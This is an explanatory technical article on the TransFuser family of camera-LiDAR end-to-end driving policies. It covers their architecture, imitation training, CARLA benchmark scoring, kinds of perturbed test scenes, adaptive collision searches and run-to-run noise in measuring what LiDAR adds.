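# TransFuser and camera-LiDAR driving policies: sensor fusion and sensitivity to perturbed scenes

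## End-to-end driving and how it is tested in simulation

An end-to-end driving policy is a neural network that turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Conventional self-driving software splits that job among separate programs for finding cars and lanes, forecasting where the cars will go, and choosing a path. Developers of an end-to-end policy instead train the whole network on examples of good driving. TransFuser is a family of such policies. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, published the first version in 2021. That version combines camera images with a LiDAR (laser) scan inside one network, a technique called sensor fusion, and later versions build on the same idea.

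### What a camera and a LiDAR record

A camera records the colour and brightness of light from each direction. A network can read a traffic light, lane marking or stop sign from this image, but has to infer distance from cues such as apparent size. A LiDAR measures distance directly by firing laser pulses and timing their reflections. It produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points on the surfaces the pulses hit. The points thin out far from the car and don't show whether a light is red or green. *Multi-Modal Fusion Transformer for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Prakash, Chitta and Geiger, 2021), which introduced TransFuser, illustrates the trade-off with an intersection. To cross safely, a policy needs information about both the cars approaching from the left, which are outside the camera's view, and the state of the traffic light, which the LiDAR scan doesn't capture.

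*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes two scenarios in which a later TransFuser fails despite having both sensors. In one, an emergency vehicle approaches from behind. Only the LiDAR covers the rear, and its points do not distinguish an ambulance from an ordinary vehicle, so the policy fails to give way. In the other, the policy moves into the oncoming lane to pass a construction site. It plans its return correctly while the traffic cones are in the camera image. Once they leave the image, it stays in the wrong lane, often until it hits oncoming traffic, even though the LiDAR still registers the cones. Zimmerlin and colleagues suspect that the policy relies too heavily on the camera. This is plausible, but it is based on inspecting failures, not on an experiment that removes one sensor.

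The two sensors also deliver data in different shapes. A camera image is in perspective, so a metre of road takes up many pixels near the car and very few at the horizon. TransFuser converts the LiDAR point cloud into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a picture of the scene from above at a fixed scale. In the 2022 version (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, *TransFuser*, 2022), the grid covers 32 metres ahead of the car and 16 metres to either side, in 256 by 256 cells of 12.5 centimetres. Each cell holds one count of the laser points at or below ground level and another of those above it. The planned path is a list of positions in the same view, in metres. A BEV semantic map is a similar grid whose channels hold labels for road, lanes and other road users instead of laser counts.

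### Learning from an expert

TransFuser learns by imitating an expert that drives in a simulator while a program records the sensor data and where the expert went next. The expert is a rule-based program with access to the simulator's true state, so it does not have to recognise anything from sensor data. For the 2022 model, it planned a route with a standard path-search algorithm and drove at 4 metres per second, slowing to 3 inside intersections. It forecast the position of every other road user in steps of 50 milliseconds, up to four seconds ahead in intersections and one second elsewhere, assuming that drivers would keep doing what they were doing. It stopped if its own outline overlapped another's at any future step. Chitta and colleagues collected 228,000 frames this way at two frames per second, or roughly 32 hours of driving.

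Each training example pairs an observation $\mathcal{X}$ (image and point cloud) with the expert's trajectory $\mathcal{W}$, a series of $T$ future positions called waypoints. TransFuser predicts four. Training adjusts the network to shrink the $L_1$ loss, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted waypoints $\mathbf{w}_t$ and the expert's waypoints $\mathbf{w}_t^{gt}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{w}_t - \mathbf{w}_t^{gt} \rVert_1$$

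Suppose the expert's next waypoint lies 2.0 metres straight ahead and the policy puts it 1.5 metres ahead and 0.2 metres to the left. That waypoint adds 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to the loss. It adds 0.7 whether the space on the left is empty road or a cyclist. The main training signal measures distance from the expert, and safety enters only through the expert's example. (The 2022 version also trains on side tasks such as detecting vehicles, which push the network towards representing the scene.)

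The expert's privileged knowledge can make it a poor teacher. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that their expert braked for pedestrians still hidden behind parked vehicles, so a policy imitating it had to brake for something absent from its input. When they changed the expert to brake later and harder, once the pedestrian was in plain view, policies trained on its driving hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, and the expert's own pedestrian collision rate did not change.

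### From waypoints to steering and throttle

TransFuser uses two PID controllers to turn the waypoints into steering, throttle and brake commands. A PID controller is a standard feedback device that corrects an error in proportion to its present size, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. In the 2022 version, the steering controller reduces the angle between the car's heading and the direction to the midpoint of the first two waypoints. The other controller sets throttle and brake using a target speed calculated from the spacing between waypoints. For example, if consecutive waypoints are half a second and 2 metres apart, the target speed is 4 metres per second, and if they all fall on one spot, the car stops.

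TransFuser supplements its network with a few hand-written rules. Under one of them, a car that has stood still for 55 seconds creeps forward at 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds, unless the LiDAR detects something in a small box in front of it. Latent TransFuser, the camera-only version used as a control, gives its network a fixed positional grid in place of the LiDAR input, and its creeping rule uses the network's own vehicle detections instead. A comparison between the two policies therefore includes this small difference in the safety rule as well as the difference in sensor input.

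Waypoints encode both where a car should go and how fast, and *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) showed that combining the two affects collisions. The expert used for training chose among only four target speeds, from 0 to 29 kilometres per hour, yet the TransFuser trained on it produced every speed in between. When it was uncertain whether a light would change or a cyclist would cut in, the model averaged the possible futures and slowed down. Its replacement, TransFuser++, predicts a path and, separately, a probability for each target speed. Vehicle collisions rose from 0.70 to 1.25 per kilometre when the controller received the most probable speed, but fell to 0.83 when it received a probability-weighted average, which indicates that some of the older design's caution was an unintended effect of its output format.

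### Why the test has to be closed loop

The easy way to test a policy is open loop, where the policy plans a trajectory at each moment of a recorded drive and the plan is compared with what the expert did. *iPad* (2025) describes the open-loop measure for the benchmark Bench2Drive as the average distance between the planned and expert trajectories over two seconds. The plans never move the car, which follows the expert's recorded path throughout the test.

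In a closed loop, the policy's actions change what it sees next. A slight steering error leaves the car off centre, in a position that the expert seldom or never occupied, so the next prediction is a little worse and the errors compound. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) state in *LEAD*, the paper on the sixth TransFuser, that good open-loop prediction does not necessarily produce robust closed-loop driving. Zimmerlin and colleagues examined a failure that shows a likely mechanism. At night, a pedestrian is almost invisible until the headlights catch them. The expert knows where the pedestrian is and would have braked earlier. The policy has not braked by the time the pedestrian appears, so the car is closer and moving faster than the expert's ever was in the training data, and the policy has not learned to brake in that situation.

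Surprisingly, imitation policies mostly stay on the road over long routes, which Jaeger and colleagues traced to the navigation input. The policy receives target points, which are map positions in the centre of the lane, spaced about 30 metres apart along the route. When the researchers forced the car out of its lane, it steered towards the nearest target point. A version given only commands such as "turn right" completed 56% of its routes, against 84% with target points. Staying on route therefore depends partly on accurate map positions, which the simulator supplies but which may not be available on a real street. These positions can also allow a policy to finish a route when its sensing is degraded.

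### CARLA, its scenarios and its benchmarks

The closed-loop results for TransFuser come from CARLA, an urban driving simulator that renders camera images and LiDAR scans and controls the other traffic. CARLA's designers also wrote a set of pre-crash scenarios by hand, based on crash types catalogued by the US road-safety agency NHTSA. In these scenarios, another vehicle runs a red light or a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle at a fixed place along the route. Every policy faces the same scenarios, which were not tuned to exploit any particular policy's weaknesses.

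Chitta and colleagues introduced Longest6 with the 2022 model. Its 36 routes average 1.5 kilometres and include these scenarios and as many other vehicles as the simulator can place. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 interactive scenarios.

### How the driving score works

In CARLA, route completion is the percentage of a route that the car covers. The infraction score starts at 1.0, and each offence multiplies it by a penalty: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object and 0.70 for running a red light. A route's driving score is its route completion multiplied by its infraction score, and the benchmark's overall score is the average across routes.

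A car that covers 90% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light has an infraction score of 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and a driving score of 90 × 0.42 = 37.8. A car that stops permanently halfway without an infraction scores 50. Hitting one pedestrian (0.50) lowers the score about as much as running two red lights (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). A fall in driving score can therefore mean more crashes, more traffic offences or a car that has stopped moving, so robustness studies have to report collisions separately to show which.

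On long routes, the way the driving score is calculated rewards stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their policy on 20 routes averaging 12 kilometres, in a town withheld from training. It scored 1.08 when it drove as far as it could and 3.73 when they made it stop after little more than a kilometre. Bench2Drive largely avoids this problem by using short routes, and it adds a stricter measure, the success rate, which counts only routes with a perfect score. On Bench2Drive, the same policy reached a driving score of 84.2 and a success rate of 67.3%.

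Repeated tests of one policy also give different scores, because traffic, physics and sensor noise vary from run to run. Chitta and colleagues evaluated one trained TransFuser three times on Longest6 and got driving scores from 44 to 59. On that training run alone, the camera-only Latent TransFuser scored slightly higher than the version with LiDAR (50.0 against 49.5), but over the other two training runs it did not. A gap of a few points between two single models, or between one model with and without a perturbation, is within this variation.

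Both benchmarks also use towns that the policies may have driven in during training. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect of this on a separate set of routes, where TransFuser++ scored 90 when its training had included the test towns and 70 when it had not.

### The versions of TransFuser

"TransFuser" in a robustness study can mean any of several models. For example, the TransFuser baseline in NAVSIM, a benchmark built on real-world recordings, is a hybrid with the sensor layout of the 2023 model and the training schedule of the 2022 model. The version numbers below follow the developers' current usage.

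| Version | Cameras | LiDAR coverage | Radar | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser, 2021 (v1) | One, facing forward, 100° | 32 m ahead, 16 m to each side | None | Prakash and colleagues |
| TransFuser, 2022 (v3) | Three, merged into one 132° image | 32 m ahead, 16 m to each side | None | Chitta and colleagues |
| TransFuser++, 2023 (v4) | One, facing forward, 110° | All round, 32 m in each direction | None | Jaeger and colleagues |
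| TransFuser++, 2024 update (v5) | One, facing forward, 110° | 32 m ahead, also covers the rear | None | Zimmerlin and colleagues |
| TransFuser v6, December 2025 | 140° front view or 360° | Yes, except in some test variants | Four units, except in some test variants | Nguyen and colleagues |

The sensor layouts matter because one sensor can replace another only where their fields of view overlap. In the 2022 model, both sensors face forward and neither covers the road behind. In TransFuser++, the LiDAR covers the full circle and the camera less than a third of it, so only the LiDAR can detect a car approaching from behind. The 360° version of v6 also has cameras covering the rear. Disabling the LiDAR therefore removes different information from each version, so a test result for one does not apply to the others.

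## Three kinds of perturbed scene and how sensitivity is measured

A closed-loop test in CARLA repeats a short cycle. The simulator holds a state $s_t$, which includes the road layout, the weather, every object and its appearance, and the position, heading and speed of each road user. A rendering step $\mathcal{R}$ turns that state into an observation, and the policy $\pi$ turns the observation into an action $a_t$. The simulator then computes the next state from that action and the actions $b_t$ of everyone else on the road:

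$$a_t = \pi(\mathcal{R}(s_t)), \qquad s_{t+1} = \kappa(s_t, a_t, b_t)$$

The notation is adapted from *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022), a study of adversarial traffic. Here $s_t$ includes the map, and the formula omits the goal location, which the policy also receives.

A traffic perturbation changes $b_t$, for example by making an oncoming car turn across the policy's path. A content perturbation changes which objects $s_t$ contains, where they stand or how they look. A sensor perturbation changes the output of $\mathcal{R}$ without directly changing the scene, for example by blurring the camera image or deleting some laser points. The classification depends on where the experimenter intervenes, so blurring the image is a sensor perturbation even if it makes the car brake and changes the traffic behind it.

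### Which perturbations reach which policy

For a privileged planner, $\mathcal{R}$ copies the true state into a BEV semantic map or an object list. Traffic and content perturbations change the state, so they can change the copy too. Sensor perturbations cannot affect the planner because its input does not come from a camera or LiDAR. This is a result of the experimental set-up, not evidence of robustness. On a real car, a perception program would have to produce the map or list, and its mistakes would reach the planner.

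The copy also leaves out parts of the scene. The map in *KING* has one channel for road, one for lanes and one for moving obstacles. It does not record colour, texture or weather, and it would omit an unfamiliar object that fits none of the channels. A content perturbation therefore affects a privileged planner only if the planner's input format can represent the change.

A camera-LiDAR policy can face all three kinds of perturbation, but the second sensor should help more against some than others. When another car swerves into the vehicle's path, both sensors normally detect the swerve, and the hard part is responding. When something blinds the camera, the LiDAR may still supply the missing information if it covers the same area and the network has learned to use it.

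### Cases near the boundaries

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a CARLA benchmark of unfamiliar scenes, blocks the road with a wall that carries a photograph of a road. This is a content perturbation because the camera records the wall accurately, even though the effect resembles a camera fault. The benchmark also includes parked cars turned to unusual angles. This is also a content perturbation because the cars never move, although heading is part of a vehicle's state in *KING*. A car that drove into an intersection and stopped there at an odd angle would be a traffic perturbation.

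A sticker on a stop sign is a content perturbation because it changes how an object looks. A sticker on the camera lens is a sensor perturbation, even though it could hide the same pixels in a single frame. As the car approaches, the sticker on the sign grows in the image along with the sign, while the one on the lens stays the same size.

Fog can be a content perturbation or a sensor perturbation, depending on how the experimenter produces it. Weather is part of CARLA's state, and each Longest6 route has its own combination of weather and time of day. Fog set through CARLA's weather is a content perturbation because it changes how the whole scene looks. Haze added to the finished camera image is a sensor perturbation, and it leaves the LiDAR unaffected, although real fog also scatters laser light. A driver with access to the true state can be designed to respond to weather. The expert that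 Nguyen and colleagues built for TransFuser v6, for example, slows down at night and in heavy rain.

| Case | Kind | Privileged planner receives | Camera records | LiDAR records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall with a picture of a road | Content | An obstacle, if the format includes it | What looks like a road | A flat surface |
| Parked car turned sideways | Content | A rotated outline | The car from an unusual angle | The car from an unusual angle |
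| Sticker on a stop sign | Content | No change | A partly hidden sign | Almost no change |
| Fog set in the simulator | Content | No change, unless weather is an input | Haze | Depends on the simulator's LiDAR model |
| Haze added to the camera image | Sensor | No change | Haze | No change |

### Fixed scenarios and tailored searches

Fixed scenarios, such as CARLA's hand-written ones, are the same for every policy, so the policies' collision rates can be compared directly. But these scenarios can reveal only the weaknesses that their designers thought to test.

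An adaptive test looks for weaknesses in one particular policy. A search program alters the movements of other cars, reruns the drive with the policy reacting, and repeats this until it finds a collision or runs out of time. The success rate is the share of starting scenes in which the search finds a collision. In *KING*, Hanselmann and colleagues tested two policies that each had a collision rate of about 17.5% on fixed scenarios, while searches tailored to each policy found collisions in at least 80% of scenes. *KING* calls both figures "collision rate", although the higher one measures how often a search can find some traffic in which the policy crashes, rather than how often the policy crashes in traffic chosen beforehand.

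The success rate also depends on the search algorithm. Against one policy, with the same starting scenes and time limit, seven algorithms succeeded in between 30% and 83% of cases, so a failed search is weak evidence that a policy is safe. The rate also depends on which collisions count. *KING* counts a collision only if the adversarial cars stay on the road and do not hit one another, and a looser rule would probably produce a higher rate.

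Researchers can also save the movements that a search found and reuse them as a fixed test. The attacked policy crashes in all of these scenarios by construction, so using them to compare it with another policy is unfair. The test can also exaggerate how much the attacked policy improves after retraining. When Hanselmann and colleagues trained the attacked policy further on ordinary traffic alone, its collision rate on saved scenarios fell from 100% to 57%. The other cars were now following fixed paths, so a change in driving style may have been enough to avoid them.

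### Solvable scenarios

A collision is informative about a policy only if the policy could have avoided it. Researchers usually check this by running the expert, and they count a scene as solvable if the expert finds a safe way through. By this standard, about 20% of the scenes in *KING* were not solvable.

A scenario can be solvable even if the expert fails it. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured the free space on the road instead of relying on the expert. In one set of scenarios, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 metres for a car 1.84 metres wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, so a check based on the expert would have classed all of these scenarios as unsolvable, but HiP-AD, a camera-only policy, passed cleanly in 20 of 36.

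An expert's success also doesn't show that a camera-LiDAR policy could solve the scenario, because the expert may have relied on privileged knowledge that the policy lacks.

### Paired routes, absolute drops and relative drops

Neither kind of collision test separates the effect of a perturbation from the difficulty of the underlying route. *Fail2Drive* addresses this with 100 pairs of routes. The two routes in each pair share a location and traffic configuration but differ in the perturbation, so the drop in score between them estimates the perturbation's effect.

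How well the drop in performance isolates the effect of an unfamiliar object depends on the unperturbed route. For the turned parked car, the unperturbed route has a car parked in the standard position, so the policy has to steer around a car on both routes. For the picture wall, the unperturbed route has no obstacle, so the drop combines the effect of an unfamiliar object with the effect of having to stop. Isolating the effect of the picture would require a plain wall on the unperturbed route.

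Researchers can report a drop in points or as a percentage of the starting score, and the two can rank models differently. Suppose model A completes 80% of unperturbed routes and 60% of perturbed ones, while model B falls from 40% to 28%. A still does better than B on the perturbed routes, but it loses more points (20 against 12), while B loses a larger share of its starting score (30% against 25%). The relative ranking reverses if we count failures instead of successes, because A's failures double, from 20% to 40%, while B's rise by a fifth, from 60% to 72%.

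Absolute and relative drops also rank policies differently in real results. In *Fail2Drive*, the success rate of the six-camera policy UniAD fell from 36.3% to 27.6%, and that of TransFuser++ (apparently the 2024 update, judging by its listed Bench2Drive score) fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. UniAD lost half as many percentage points, but its relative drop was slightly larger, at 24.0% against 22.2%. The benchmark's headline figure, an average success-rate drop of 22.8% across seven models, is also relative. The average absolute drop is about 15 percentage points.

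Relative changes are least reliable when the starting score is low. On one group of *Fail2Drive* scenarios, UniAD's combined score (the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate) rose by 84% under perturbation, but only from about 7 to 13, so UniAD was still failing most of the time.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) points out that a drop in score does not show whether a policy became more or less cautious. CARLA's driving score can favour the more dangerous response. Bulat and colleagues narrowed a road with two parked cars until no car could safely pass. SimLingo, a vision-language driving policy, drove on and made contact in all 12 of these runs, with an average score of 52.2. The three drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Another policy that never stopped averaged 36.1, so the score does not consistently reward driving on. Bulat and colleagues therefore report,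 for each road width, the probability that the policy attempts to pass and the probability that it passes without contact.

### What a fair test of fusion needs

To measure what LiDAR contributes, researchers need to train the same network on the same data with and without it, then test both versions on the same scenarios. Comparing TransFuser with a privileged planner doesn't isolate the effect of LiDAR, because the inputs and networks both differ. Switching off the LiDAR in a TransFuser trained with it only measures the response to a sensor fault, since a network trained without LiDAR might drive much better.

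Chitta and colleagues designed Latent TransFuser for this comparison. It replaces the LiDAR input with two channels of left-right and front-back coordinates, and its network, training procedure and side tasks match those of the 2022 TransFuser. With three trained copies combined into one driver, TransFuser scored 47.3 on Longest6 and Latent TransFuser scored 37.3. With a single copy of each, the scores were 42.5 and 42.2, although Latent TransFuser still had a LiDAR-based safety check in those runs. The ten-point advantage therefore may not hold for a single network.

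Nguyen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with TransFuser v6, training three copies of each version with the same 360° cameras. Adding LiDAR raised the driving score from 91.6 to 94.7 on Bench2Drive and from 43 to 52 on Longest6 v2. Adding radar instead gave 94.2 and 52, so the benefit doesn't appear to be specific to LiDAR. These were ordinary routes, so the results don't show whether either sensor reduces the damage from a perturbation.

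Testing for protection takes four conditions, with and without LiDAR on both clean and perturbed routes. The quantity of interest is the difference between two drops:

$$\text{protection} = (\text{clean} - \text{perturbed})_{\text{camera only}} - (\text{clean} - \text{perturbed})_{\text{camera and LiDAR}}$$

Each of the four scores varies from run to run, so this difference is noisier than any one of them.

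### How much scores vary by chance

Chitta and colleagues measured this noise by training each model three times and evaluating each trained copy three times on Longest6. The training seed determines the network's random starting weights and how its training data is ordered and altered.

| Training run | Latent TransFuser: three evaluations | Mean | TransFuser: three evaluations | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
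| 1 | 48.82, 50.12, 51.07 | 50.00 | 59.45, 44.15, 44.87 | 49.49 |
| 2 | 44.53, 54.35, 52.57 | 50.48 | 51.50, 50.91, 52.35 | 51.59 |
| 3 | 51.15, 48.10, 49.80 | 49.68 | 59.76, 57.39, 52.88 | 56.68 |

The range mentioned earlier, from 44.15 to 59.45 for one trained TransFuser, is the widest of the six. Chitta and colleagues concluded that evaluation was the main source of variation and training a considerable secondary one. Across all nine evaluations, TransFuser averaged 52.6 and Latent TransFuser 50.1. This 2.5-point gap is much smaller than the 7-point gap between TransFuser's best and worst training runs. The study is also an imperfect test of LiDAR because a safety check was active throughout every drive, and the Latent TransFuser runs apparently used its LiDAR version.

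The table gives a rough idea of how large an effect must be to distinguish it from noise. Within a training run, a single TransFuser evaluation has a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. If noise is similar and independent in all four conditions, a protection estimate based on one evaluation of each has a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. Researchers would need five evaluations per condition for a 10-point protective effect to reach twice its standard error, before allowing for differences between training runs.

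These figures apply to the long, crowded routes of Longest6, and scores on other benchmarks can vary less. In *MOVER* (2026), a paper on a driving planner, two training runs of one comparison model scored 89.5 and 87.4 on 220 routes. Their success rates differed by 2.3 points, or five routes.

Fixing the simulator's random seed does not remove the noise. Bulat and colleagues ran one scenario five times with the same traffic seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine diverged. Repeated evaluations can average out this variation, but not the variation between training runs. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues evaluated each model with three seeds but trained only one copy, so retraining the same model could produce a different drop.

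## How TransFuser combines camera and LiDAR

The 2022 version of TransFuser has one branch for the camera image and another for the LiDAR grid. The branches exchange information at four stages. The network then merges their outputs into a single summary and uses it to plan the path. Chitta and colleagues describe the design in enough detail to trace where each sensor's data goes, and therefore where a fault in one sensor could spread.

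### From sensor readings to tokens

One camera faces forward, and the other two are turned 60 degrees to the left and right. The software crops each picture to 320 by 160 pixels, which removes the distortion near the edges, and combines the three into one image of 704 by 160 pixels that spans 132 degrees. This is wide enough to show both near and far traffic lights in all of CARLA's public towns. A 90-degree view gave a lower driving score on Longest6, 42.2 compared with 49.5 to 56.7 for three training runs of the standard model.

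The LiDAR branch starts from the 256 by 256 cell, two-channel grid of laser counts described earlier. A third channel marks the next target point on the same grid.

Each input passes through its own convolutional network, which applies small learned filters across a grid in several stages. Each stage produces a coarser grid with more numbers in each cell. The image branch starts from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, while the LiDAR branch starts from random weights. The last stage outputs a 22 by 5 grid for the image and an 8 by 8 grid for the LiDAR input, both with 1,512 numbers in each cell.

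TransFuser treats each cell as a token (one item in a list), which gives 110 image tokens and 64 LiDAR tokens. Each image token corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, and each LiDAR token to a patch of ground 4 metres square.

### How attention mixes the tokens

A transformer is a network that updates each token using a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the list. TransFuser puts the image and LiDAR tokens into one list, so a LiDAR token can draw on image tokens and the reverse. The list is a table $\mathbf{F}^{in}$ with 174 rows, one per token. Three matrices of learned weights, $\mathbf{M}^q$, $\mathbf{M}^k$ and $\mathbf{M}^v$, turn each row into a query, a key and a value:

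$$\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{F}^{in}\mathbf{M}^q, \qquad \mathbf{K} = \mathbf{F}^{in}\mathbf{M}^k, \qquad \mathbf{V} = \mathbf{F}^{in}\mathbf{M}^v$$

$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^T}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)\mathbf{V}, \qquad \mathbf{F}^{out} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{A}) + \mathbf{F}^{in}$$

The product $\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^T$ scores every token's query against every token's key. Dividing by $\sqrt{D_k}$, where $D_k$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function turns each token's 174 scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. Multiplying these weights by $\mathbf{V}$ gives each token its mixture of values. A small network, the MLP, processes the mixture, and the result is added to what the token held before.

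Suppose a LiDAR token that covers a car at a junction scores 2 with an image token that covers a traffic light, 1 with a neighbouring LiDAR token and 0 with a patch of sky. If these were the only tokens, the softmax weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Two thirds of the mixture would come from the traffic light, even though the light and the car are in different places and were recorded by different sensors.

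The formula doesn't specify which part of the image matches which patch of ground, so the network has to learn this from the training drives. A positional embedding helps somewhat by marking each token's place in its grid with a learned set of numbers.

TransFuser has four transformers, one at each stage of the two convolutional branches. Each transformer has four attention layers, and each layer runs four versions of its calculation, called heads, in parallel. The grids at the earlier stages are larger, so the network first averages them down to 22 by 5 and 8 by 8 cells, then enlarges the transformer's output and adds it to the features in each branch. Each branch therefore keeps its own fine detail and receives coarse information from the other.

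### From two branches to four waypoints

After the fourth exchange, the network averages each grid over all its cells and converts the result into a vector of 512 numbers. It then adds the image and LiDAR vectors entry by entry. Later steps receive only the sum, so they cannot separate the image's contribution from the LiDAR's.

Another small network shrinks this vector to 64 numbers and passes it to a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that produces a sequence one step at a time and keeps a short memory of earlier steps. The GRU starts at the car's own position, (0, 0). At each step it takes the current position and the target point and outputs a displacement, which is added to the current position to give the next waypoint. The model therefore receives the target point in two places, the LiDAR grid and the GRU.

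All the sensor data comes from a single moment, so the input contains no direct measurement of how fast other vehicles are moving. A car waiting at a junction can look much like one driving through it. Chitta and colleagues used a single moment because earlier imitation-learning studies had found that adding past frames may not help, but they also wrote that past frames are probably necessary for reducing collisions at intersections.

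The 2022 model doesn't receive the car's speed as input either, whereas the 2021 version did. When Chitta and colleagues put the speed back in, the driving score was 45.4, compared with 56.7 for the best of their three standard training runs. The worst of those runs scored 49.5, so the speed input could lower the score by much less than 11 points.

### Why a correct detection need not govern the path

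During training, the network also learns four auxiliary tasks, which are extra predictions made from the same features. The image branch predicts the depth of each pixel and sorts pixels into seven classes, including vehicle, pedestrian and red light. The LiDAR branch predicts a small map of road and lane markings, and the position, size and heading of other vehicles, but neither task covers pedestrians.

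Without any of these tasks, the model scored 44.3 and completed 78% of its routes, compared with 92% for the best standard run. Removing one task at a time gave scores between 51.0 and 56.2, all within the range of the standard training runs. Similarly, in *NAVSIM* (2024), a study on recorded real-world driving, TransFuser scored 84.0 without vehicle detection, within the 83.3 to 84.4 range of its three standard runs. Removing the map task lowered the score to 81.6.

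The waypoint network receives only an averaged summary of the features used to predict the auxiliary outputs, not the detected vehicles or predicted map themselves. Training on detection pushes those features to contain information about vehicles, but the waypoint network doesn't have to use it. A correctly placed box around a car is therefore stronger evidence that the LiDAR branch detected the car than that the planned path takes account of it.

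Jaeger and colleagues found a night-time scene in which TransFuser predicted the road layout accurately, but its waypoints pointed towards a distant target point and led the car into the opposing lane. They suspected the cause was the averaging step, which discards each feature's position in the grid. When they replaced it with a transformer decoder that reads all 64 LiDAR-branch tokens, route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre.

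Averaging is probably only part of the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues found that the pull towards target points persisted in the 2024 TransFuser++, which already had such a decoder. They attributed this to the GRU, a narrow final step with 64 internal numbers that received the target point directly. Removing the GRU and supplying the target point as a token alongside the scene raised the driving score on Longest6 v2 from 34.1 to 40.7, averaged over three training runs.

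### Late fusion, geometric fusion and Latent TransFuser

Chitta and colleagues compared TransFuser with three alternatives that share most of its parts. Late fusion keeps the two branches but removes the transformers, so camera and LiDAR information is combined only when the two 512-number vectors are added.

Geometric fusion replaces the transformers with a calculation based on the sensors' positions. For each cell of the LiDAR grid, it picks five laser points at random, finds where they would appear in the camera image, and adds the image features found there to the cell. It does the reverse for each image pixel. A cell can therefore receive image information only about its own location, so this step can't link a car on one side of a junction to a traffic light on the other.

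Latent TransFuser keeps the transformers, but its second branch starts from the fixed coordinate grid instead of LiDAR data. The branch must still predict the map and the vehicles as seen from above. All its information about the scene comes from the image through attention, so the transformers learn to convert a perspective view into a top-down one.

For each model, the table gives results for three trained copies combined into one driver. The leaderboard is CARLA's official ranking on 100 secret routes.

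| Method | Uses LiDAR | Longest6 driving score | Longest6 route completion | Vehicle collisions per km (Longest6) | Leaderboard driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | Yes | 22.47 | 83% | 4.63 | 26.07 |
| Geometric fusion | Yes | 27.32 | 91% | 4.64 | 41.70 |
| Latent TransFuser | No | 37.31 | 95% | 3.66 | 45.20 |
| TransFuser | Yes | 47.30 | 93% | 2.45 | 61.18 |

Latent TransFuser, which uses only cameras, beat late fusion and geometric fusion, which both use LiDAR. This doesn't show that LiDAR made driving worse, because Latent TransFuser also has attention, which late fusion lacks. Chitta and colleagues suggest that late and geometric fusion fail to relate parts of the scene that are far apart, and so drive toward the goal without responding to obstacles.

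An earlier test by Prakash and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of adding LiDAR without attention, because its camera-only model had no second branch. On long routes in a town withheld from training, the camera-only model scored 26.5, late fusion 31.3, geometric fusion 25.3 and the 2021 TransFuser 33.2. The standard deviations were between 4 and 6 points, so these results don't show a large benefit or a large harm from LiDAR.

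TransFuser's average collision rate was strongly affected by a few Longest6 routes with dense multi-lane traffic, according to Chitta and colleagues. It failed at merging on these routes and had more than 20 collisions. LAV, another camera-LiDAR policy in the same test, hit only 0.83 vehicles per kilometre, but it completed 70% of its routes and scored 32.7 overall. The expert hit 0.28 vehicles per kilometre.

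### How much LiDAR adds on ordinary routes

TransFuser beat Latent TransFuser by 10 points on Longest6 and 16 on the leaderboard. Its lead on Longest6 came from committing fewer infractions (infraction scores of 0.50 and 0.38, where higher is better), as both completed nearly all of their routes. Its lead on the leaderboard came from completing 87% of its routes, compared with 66% for Latent TransFuser, while their infraction scores were almost equal at 0.71 and 0.72. Since infractions accumulate with distance, this suggests that TransFuser also drove more safely per kilometre on the leaderboard.

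The advantage shrinks when single models drive. In the repeated Longest6 evaluations, each Latent TransFuser run averaged about 50, and the TransFuser runs averaged 49.5, 51.6 and 56.7. The late-fusion runs averaged 33.3 to 40.6, and the geometric fusion runs averaged 37.0 to 49.3. These scores aren't directly comparable with the combined-driver results, because the safety check was active throughout these drives but only during creeping in the combined-driver tests.

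Combining three copies of each model accounts for part of the original 10-point gap. It raised TransFuser's Longest6 score from 42.5 to 47.3, but lowered Latent TransFuser's from 42.2 to 36.2 in the version with the LiDAR-based check. Chitta and colleagues suggest that TransFuser gained more because its training runs differed more from one another. If so, some of the gap reflects the benefit of averaging dissimilar models.

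| Test | Version and set-up | Camera only | Camera and LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 | 2022, three copies combined | 37.3 | 47.3 |
| Longest6 | 2022, single copy | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| Longest6 | 2022, single copies, safety check throughout | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| Leaderboard | 2022, three copies combined | 45.2 | 61.2 |
| Leaderboard | 2022, single copy | 42.4 | 50.6 |
| Leaderboard | 2022, single copy, safety check throughout | 47.1 | 41.9 |
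| NAVSIM | NAVSIM's own version, three training runs | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| Bench2Drive | v6, three training runs | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Longest6 v2 | v6, three training runs | 43 | 52 |

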